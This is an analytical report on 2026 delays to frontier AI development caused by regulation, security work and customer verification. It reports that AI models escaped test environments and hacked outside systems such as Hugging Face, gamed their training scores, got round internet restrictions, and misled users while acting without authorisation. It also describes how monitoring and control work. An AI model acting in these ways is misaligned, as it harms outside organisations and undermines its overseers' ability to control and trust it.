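Europe provides the best evidence that ordinary law can delay AI models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the same was true of 7% in the UK. It attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. These attributions are tentative because companies rarely explain their delays fully.

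The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle only text. Britain and the EU have similar privacy laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how those laws apply to language models. Uncertainty about a law can therefore cause a delay that its text doesn't require.

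Few of these delays affected frontier models. Meta had the most, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached its web users 71 days late, though European software developers could use the model from the first day. A delay in Europe doesn't stop a company from using a model for its own research or selling it elsewhere. It would slow development only if the lost European sales left the company short of money.

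Delays have become less common as companies have hired compliance staff and regulators have clarified the rules. GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier for Europeans, since the June export order cut off their access to Fable 5 as well.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or order the company to withdraw it. A developer that could easily pay a fine of eleven days' revenue might still change its testing to avoid losing the European market.

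## How security work has slowed training

Security problems have visibly delayed the training of frontier models, which lawsuits and American AI laws have not. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their most advanced training, mostly for two to six weeks. They did so because their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and because they feared that thieves, perhaps working for a foreign government, might copy the next model's weights.

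### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and four services that OpenAI has not named, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems. Over the next four months it made these decisions:

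| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service it uses for training, then restored it with tight restrictions |
| 7 August | Added restrictions for Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some RL training for two weeks, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold |
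| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The two-week pause covered RL training on the newest models OpenAI meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed the research workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, but in mid-August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, told TIME that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

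The large run was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it once the new security requirements were in place but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI did not say when the hold on the large run began, but if it began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the other reason was Astra's cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, that means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human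 guidance. OpenAI concluded by September that Astra had reached this level. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so some of the delay would probably have happened even without the incident.

### Where the computing power went

A developer that cannot use its chips to train one model can often use them to train another. According to data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the July shutdown sharply reduced the company's RL computing, but the August restrictions mainly shifted chips to other models. In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

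These percentages also show roughly how big the two groups were. If A is the computing power that Astra-class models used before the change and B is what the others used:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class work was therefore using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. By then, Astra-class work was using less than usual, and more than half of it was runs to test the new safeguards.

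So the August restrictions mostly moved research from one model to others. OpenAI's researchers presumably valued the replacement work less, since they had not chosen it before the restrictions, but some of what they learned may still help Astra's successors. The July shutdown probably prevented more research, because it affected the whole training service at once.

The possible financial loss was large, but OpenAI could afford it. The company trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $3 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many stood idle. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face incident probably took another $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

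### Did Astra come out late?

OpenAI says it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release, but doesn't say by how much. The delay is very unlikely to have been more than a few weeks, because the model came out only 69 days after the limited release of GPT-5.6. The hold on the large run didn't add to that delay, since that run was for later versions.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If it used the large run, the hold could have delayed it, but OpenAI has not said whether it did. Customers would have had an update sooner if OpenAI had not held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The company said that model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These safety faults would also matter to businesses that trust the product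 with their files, so OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone.

Bloomberg also reported in November that OpenAI had "only recently resumed" training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. This may refer to the restart in August or to another restart after a later pause that OpenAI has not described in detail. If there was a second pause, the total delay was longer than the August and September statements suggest.

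### A fifth more computing power

The pause ended, but OpenAI now runs much heavier monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

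OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. RL needs plenty of it, because the model has to attempt every task. For a developer with no spare chips, the monitoring makes training longer:

extra days = days of RL × share of computing spent on monitored inference × 0.2

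If RL takes 40 of the 100 days of training in the worked example, and 70% of its computing power goes on monitored attempts, monitoring makes training 5.6 days longer. Pretraining involves no such attempts, so monitoring should hardly affect it. A developer with spare chips would avoid the delay but spend more.

The monitoring also covers Astra whenever OpenAI runs it with tools inside the company. It therefore adds overhead to the AI agents that help researchers, and this could slow research a little even between training runs.

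### Anthropic's suspended tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In its October prospectus, the company raised the number to four models, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model changed settings on an outside system and read somebody's personal data, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. Anthropic blamed a mistake in setting up the tests and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

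Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a way to score the results. By 31 August the tests and most of the RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

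Suspending a training environment slows a model's progress at the skills that environment teaches, in this case probably hacking more than, say, writing. Suspending a test can delay a release if the release has to wait for the test, as it did for the internal test in the worked example. Anthropic has not said that either suspension delayed a particular model.

The company had already spent much of the spring on related problems. In February it threw away three days of RL on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its scoring. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them, such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating. Not all of that month counts as a delay caused by safety work, because a freeze on changes does not necessarily stop training, and repairing a broken task makes the model better as well as safer.

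Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining and RL for security work, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. Moving product engineers mainly delays products. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the more than 100 employees who moved to safety work in the autumn came from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, so their move reduced capability research more directly.

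### One delay, announced twice

Anthropic's longest known training delay was a precaution against theft. The company told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its weights. A month later, Amodei announced the six-week delay described earlier.

The two announcements probably describe the same delay, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues. The prospectus appeared on 26 October, shortly before pretraining was due to start in November, and both announcements give protecting model weights as a main reason for the delay. Counting them separately would roughly double the estimate of time lost.

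Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also described two other kinds of delay. Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. METR thinks AI explains much of Anthropic's recent speed, so limiting staff use could slow research even while training continued.

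Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic really lost six weeks because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training starts. Tech Trenches still believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have finished pretraining one set of models and be turning to their post-training, as it would have done anyway. If so, or if the chips for the new model were not going to be ready before January, the security work took money and effort but delayed training little or not at all.

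### Keeping out a foreign government

Anthropic's spring security effort began partly because it thought Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. How much more work is needed depends on who those attackers are. RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024:

| Level | Attackers that the protection should mostly stop |
|---|---|
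| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The best state hacking agencies, in operations they treat as a top priority |

Public estimates of how close developers are to SL5 are rough and dated. In 2025 one AI safety researcher thought they were at least several years from even a reduced version of it. RAND had noted that some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet, such as special hardware for running a model while keeping its weights secure. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a RAND level in its August account of its security work, so it is hard to tell how much closer that work brought them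 to SL5.

Stronger security slows research because it restricts the people, data and software that researchers rely on, most obviously by limiting who can use the newest model. A foreign agency could bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone with access, so a developer would have to keep many of its researchers away from the weights and discourage teams from sharing results. Researchers without access would have to work on older models or ask a colleague to run their experiments.

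The network also has to let very little data out. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs a little over two days to copy them. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes more than six years. But at that speed, a researcher who wants to take 5 gigabytes of experimental results out of the same network has to wait almost six days. In practice the developer would let approved data out faster, but someone would have to approve it.

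Approval delays add up when each experiment depends on the last. A sequence of 30 three-day experiments takes 90 days, or 120 if each also needs a day for approval. Experiments that can run side by side are delayed much less, which is one reason a developer might respond by running more of them at once and using more chips.

AI researchers also use many free outside programs, some maintained by one person in their spare time, and a spy could tamper with any of them. A developer could write its own replacements, but that takes engineers and time, and new software with few users often contains undiscovered flaws.

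These restrictions would also slow safety research, perhaps more than capability research. Much safety research involves testing the strongest available model in many different ways, which requires the wide access that makes theft easier. OpenAI's decision to move safety work to its secure environments first would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Chosen delays

The pauses of 2026 support the view that security now limits frontier developers more than the lawsuits or the Pentagon dispute do, because they affected training itself at two of the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause, but a risk that changes what a company does is a constraint whether or not anybody forced the company to respond. OpenAI also had little choice about its July shutdown, because it had just found that agents had compromised its research systems. Anthropic's six-week delay was much closer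 to a free choice, since no incident had prompted it.

The choice matters for predicting how long such delays will last, because a developer that can end a pause whenever it likes will tend to end it before it becomes very expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit group on AI standards, told Nolan that developers need predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

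The delays were also short compared with those caused by technical problems. If gw's account is right, OpenAI lost about two years to a failure to scale up pretraining, roughly eighteen times the longest possible hold on the large RL run. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Investors did not seem to mind the training delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence, because the company was joining a major share index that day and index funds had to buy its shares. Anthropic had warned investors that such measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

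METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, the spring freeze and the summer pauses did not stop progress from speeding up, but six weeks without progress now sets Anthropic back about as far as twelve weeks would have a year ago. If research keeps accelerating, pauses of the same length will set it back further.

### Paying once or paying every time

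Some of the security work done in 2026 should not need repeating, because each company can train its next model on the improved systems from the first day. OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services and moved workloads into better-isolated environments. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and has retired old infrastructure.

Other security work will recur. Monitoring uses extra computing power for as long as it runs, and staff have to check each new RL environment. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for every model that reaches the Critical level, and Astra's successors will presumably reach it too. More capable models are better at escaping test environments and more attractive to thieves, so each new model may need stronger protection.

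Over several models, a recurring delay slows a developer much more than a single one. If a developer builds a new generation every 24 weeks, a single six-week delay adds 6% to the time it needs for four generations, while a six-week delay in every generation adds 25%.

Anthropic's record in 2026 looks more like the second case. It ran a company-wide security effort in the spring, suspended tests and training in the summer, and postponed pretraining in the autumn. Each round dealt with something the previous one had missed or left unfinished. The spring effort neglected tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened. This pattern could fade as the companies run out of obvious gaps, just as delays to European releases became rarer once developers had hired compliance staff. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, which would also make each round faster,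 although attackers will have better models too.

Even if security work recurs, it need not delay training each time. If a developer upgrades its security for the next model while the present one is still training, it has time to finish the work and start the next training run on schedule. To do this, it must know in advance what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI did not learn that Astra might reach the Critical level until it tested Astra itself, and by then it was already running workloads that did not meet the stricter standard.

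## Who may use the models: fraud, copying and customer checks

Even if a model's weights are secure, a developer that sells access to it has to tell genuine customers from criminals, hostile states, competitors and people in countries where it refuses to sell. Mistakes have exposed developers to copying and hacking, and worries about misuse have delayed some releases. There is no public evidence that these problems have delayed the training of a frontier model.

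### Customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Anthropic keeps earning money from suspected rule-breakers while it investigates them (The Indian Express, 2026).

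Some of the rule-breaking is resale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so middlemen open accounts elsewhere and resell access. The Russian site Sostav reports in *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) that Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September and blocked Russian accounts in large numbers in October. A Russian programmer who pays a middleman for access to Claude to get help with a website breaks the same rules as a spy but does much less harm. Anthropic has not published how much of its revenue from rule-breakers comes from each kind of user.

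State hackers probably account for very little of it. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 targets. An identity check might not have stopped the group, because an intelligence agency can supply a real passport or set up a real company. Developers have to detect such customers by what they do with the model.

Criminals can also take over a genuine customer's account, which has a clean payment record. Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI assets, including companies' cloud computing quotas, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

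Anthropic cannot monitor all its customers equally closely. It told investors that its customer verification varies by access channel, NDTV Profit reports. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through Amazon and Google, which bill customers on its behalf, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). For those sales, Anthropic depends partly on what two competitors know about its customers.

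### Copying a model through its answers

A company that wants to distil a rival's model first needs access, which it can buy from a reseller. It then sends the model large numbers of prompts about the skills it wants, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 more, as Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

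| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, planning long tasks |

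These are Anthropic's own counts, and Alibaba declined to comment. Anthropic based its attribution of the February campaigns on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*. Over those 45 days, the accounts together had 640,000 exchanges a day, but the average account had only about 26, which a busy programmer could easily match. A limit on each account's usage would therefore have done little to stop the copying. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by checking accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. The resellers make copying harder to detect by mixing it with ordinary customers'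 requests, and one of their networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Copying on this scale is cheap. An exchange with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would cost $0.20 at Fable 5's prices. At that length, 28.8 million exchanges would cost about $5.8 million, compared with about $210 million for a training run of 10^26 operations. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, Alibaba would have paid $58 million, at most 3.5% of what Anthropic earned from rule-breakers. Most of that revenue probably came from people who wanted to use Claude rather than copy it.

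### Washington's accusation and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data they say DeepSeek took from other models.

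The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Shepard (2026), *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. According to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

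Some Chinese developers have published papers about distilling American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including one describing how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

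Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The US agencies infer the importance of copying from the scale of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, but that doesn't mean it depended on Claude 87 times as much. A few thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model considerably, and millions of poor ones may add little. The scale shows that the companies found copying worthwhile, but not how good their models would have been without it.

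The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflict. They write that DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but that would not explain the original R1, which surprised the industry in early 2025.

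Anthropic has an interest in stressing distillation because doing so helps it defend chip export controls, which it supports. Critics cite good Chinese models as evidence that those controls fail. Anthropic replies, plausibly, that the models depend "in significant part" on American ones and that copying at scale also requires advanced chips.

### Identity checks and false alarms

The simplest defence is to ask customers who they are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters most often exploited. Genuine applicants through these routes include students and new companies, who often have little paperwork to show.

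Anthropic could check its biggest customers fairly easily. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, about 11,900 large customers bring in 74% of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones bring in the other 26%. If Anthropic asked all the smaller customers for a passport and lost a tenth of their spending as a result, its revenue would fall by 2.6%, or about $440 million a quarter at the third-quarter rate. It would also have to protect millions of identity documents from thieves.

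Automatic detection causes less trouble for each customer, but it will often flag honest ones. Suppose 25,000 of the 40 million small accounts are fraudulent, about as many as in the Alibaba campaign. A detector that catches 99% of them and flags 1% of honest accounts would flag about 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 400,000 honest ones, so roughly 94% of the flagged accounts would be honest.

This matters because the US agencies advise developers to act on suspicion. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes suggestions such as limiting the depth of a model's reasoning for suspected copiers or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer who was wrongly suspected would think the product had got worse, and could not appeal against a decision they didn't know about. Comparing groups of accounts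 should produce fewer false alarms than judging each account alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also share information about copying attempts, which loses them few customers but spreads data about suspects more widely.

### Keeping records

A developer has to keep prompts to find accounts that send similar ones over several weeks. These records also help it reconstruct an attack afterwards. But a hospital or law firm may refuse to use a model if the developer keeps confidential material, even briefly.

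Anthropic may already have lost business this way. Mowshowitz considers the company's third-quarter growth of about 45% in three months disappointing, and he mentions Fable's data retention issues when discussing it. He also mentions unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, so data retention is only one possible cause.

### Restricted programmes

A developer can also give its most dangerous models only to organisations it has vetted. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and repair software flaws. About two months later, it released Fable to the public.

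Such a programme makes most customers wait, and the developer gives up most of the sales it could have made in the meantime. But the developer needed some of those two months to build Fable's safeguards, so the restriction did not cause the whole wait. The programme may also have a commercial benefit. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is impressive.

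Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose making this kind of restriction permanent. Anyone could use simple teaching systems anonymously. More capable systems would require registration, and still more capable ones would also require proof of identity. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models. Regulators or an independent standards body would decide which tier each system belongs in. A developer whose best model fell under the strictest rules would have to offer most of its small customers a weaker one.

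The proposal depends on keeping frontier weights private, because a developer can cut off a user of a hosted model but can't take back weights that people have downloaded. If a Chinese company distils a restricted model into its own and publishes the weights, anyone can download a model with many of the same skills. Users may also be able to remove any safeguards the company adds. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight Llama models with less than $200 of computing.

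### Sorting users by nationality

Under another order like the one in June, a developer that screened users by nationality could keep serving Americans but would still lose its foreign customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States in September 2025. Foreign customers accounted for a little over a third of Anthropic's sales that year. At the third-quarter rate of sales, a ban on foreigners that covered every model would cost Anthropic more than $5.6 billion a quarter. A ban that covered only one new model would cost less, because many customers would use an older one.

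Business customers would have to do some of the checking too. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach a restricted model, including through automated tools that send it requests in the background. A firm that uses Claude inside its sales software might have to ask its staff about their citizenship.

Customers who lose access may not come back. Fortune suggested after the June order that foreign customers might switch to domestic models, though Europe had no real alternative of its own. This has already happened in China. Tobin reported in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that when OpenAI blocked Chinese access in July 2024, programmers switched to open models, at first mostly Meta's, and that within a year DeepSeek and Alibaba had released some of the world's best. Chinese developers had plenty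 of state support and might have built these models anyway, but the block removed an American competitor from their home market.

### What Anthropic would lose by enforcing its rules

If Anthropic had removed all its rule-breaking customers at the start of the third quarter, and they accounted for the same share of revenue as over the nine months, it would have lost:

5% × $16.8 billion ≈ $0.8 billion

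7% × $16.8 billion ≈ $1.2 billion

The company's amended prospectus puts third-quarter revenue slightly higher, at $16.96 billion, which doesn't change the rounded results.

Anthropic expects this share to fall as enforcement improves, and its tighter checks in August and September may already have removed some of these customers. Others would keep paying under different terms. For example, someone in France who had bought cheap access from a reseller could open an ordinary account.

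The computing needed to serve paying customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Removing the rule-breakers would therefore have increased the third-quarter operating loss by roughly $0.7 billion to $1.0 billion, from $567 million to between $1.3 billion and $1.6 billion. That looks bad in a prospectus, but Anthropic held more than a hundred times the increase in cash and short-term investments. Its quarterly revenue was also growing so fast that two or three weeks of growth would have replaced what it lost.

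As in the Pentagon dispute, the chip shortage would probably have reduced the real loss, because other customers were waiting for the capacity. Anthropic could also have given the freed chips to its researchers, and stricter enforcement would then have sped up the next model.

Anthropic has given up customers on this scale before. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $250 million a year would have been about 5% of it. A year later its quarterly revenue was twelve times as high.

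### When account security could slow the next model

In the worked example, customer checks would mostly affect sales after the release on day 235, so they can shrink the market for a finished model without delaying its successor. But they can delay the release itself if the developer will not launch until its defences are ready, as when Anthropic held back some models to improve its filters against misuse.

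Defences have to be ready at launch because copiers move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that added its detectors a month after launch would have given copiers a month of nearly unrestricted access. Engineers can avoid this by building and testing the detectors on older models while the new model is still training.

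A failure could do more damage if it led to a government order. The June order suggests that officials will act against a developer over misuse, but so far they have treated distillation differently. The September document contains advice for American developers, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened the Chinese companies with sanctions. In June two senators planned an amendment that would also punish those who copy the models. If Congress instead made developers liable for selling to a customer using a false identity, they might have to verify every customer before offering a new model, which could delay releases.

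Copying could also hurt a developer by letting rivals catch up sooner. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until somebody matches it, and distillation cuts the time a Chinese rival needs from nine months to five. The developer loses $4 billion, several times the quarterly cost of removing rule-breakers. But if another American developer matches the model after three months, the extra income ends then, and the Chinese copy takes away very little of it. Leading American developers are usually about that close, so distillation probably costs the leader less than ordinary competition does. It would cost more if Chinese companies sold their copies so cheaply that every American developer had to cut prices, since they all pay for new chips partly with customer revenue.

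## How forecasters could test the claim

The claim that law, security and politics limit frontier developers more than the difficulty of building better models does is too vague to resolve as it stands. Two people can agree about every event of 2026 and still disagree about the claim. Forecasters could test it by keeping a shared record of delays and by asking questions on which the two sides expect different answers.

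### A record of delays

The longest delay of 2026 became public only months later. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) notes that the company cited severe cyber risk. Anthropic was still repairing the model's reinforcement learning in February, so ordinary development may account for some of the delay.

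OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

| Developer | Model | What was delayed | Days | Stated cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | General release | 101–128 | Cyber risk | Tech Trenches |
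| Anthropic | Fable 5 | Public access | 19 | US export order | FutureSearch |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Broad release | At least 12 | US government request | Altman on X |
| OpenAI | Models due for release | RL training | 14 | Hugging Face incident, Astra's hacking ability | Forlini |
| OpenAI | Later versions of Astra | Largest planned RL run | Up to 39 | The same | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Unreleased models | Higher-risk RL | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic |
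| OpenAI | Most powerful models | Training | Unknown | Agent got round internet restrictions | Digital Trends |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | 17–47 | Misled users, acted without asking | Digital Trends |
| Anthropic | Next frontier model | Start of pretraining | At least 42 | Security of weights, alignment | StanislavKrym, quoting Amodei |

The range for Mythos allows for any starting date in February and ends with Fable 5's launch on 9 June. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so its count runs from October to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The column's total would be misleading, because some of OpenAI's delays overlapped and the column mixes days of lost customer access with days of lost training.

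### Deciding what to count

Many delays have more than one cause. In the worked example, removing the waits for both the chips and the secure environment would save 90 days. One way to divide those days, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average the days saved when each wait is removed first and when it is removed last. Removing the wait for chips saves nothing if done first and 60 days if done last, so its share is 30 days. Removing the wait for the secure environment saves 30 days if done first and 90 if done last, so its share is 60 days.

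Outsiders rarely have the dates this rule needs. Without them, a record-keeper should label the delay "mixed" and calculate each total twice, once including all the mixed days and once excluding them.

Forecasters should count voluntary pauses that actually delay training or a release, but mark them as voluntary. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relays online comments that safety could become a standard excuse for training runs that went badly, since outsiders can't tell the two apart. A pause should therefore stay "unconfirmed" until the developer repeats its safety explanation in a document that carries legal risk, or an evaluator inside the company confirms it. Anthropic's pretraining delay meets this standard because it appears in the prospectus. Forecasters should still keep that entry open until training starts, because WPXI reports that Amodei said he would extend the delay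 if safety progress was not good enough by January.

The record should accept new entries for a year after each calendar year ends, because some delays become public late. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) appeared eight days before OpenAI described its training pause, and the Mythos delay took about four months to become public. Some entries will still lack a duration. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security had caused significant delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), but it gave a duration only for the two-week pause.

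Hidden delays create a worse problem because developers have more reason to announce a safety pause than to admit that a training run failed. A record built from announcements will therefore make security look more important than technical trouble. For example, the table would omit the two years that OpenAI may have lost to failed pretraining, an estimate that comes from gw's reconstruction.

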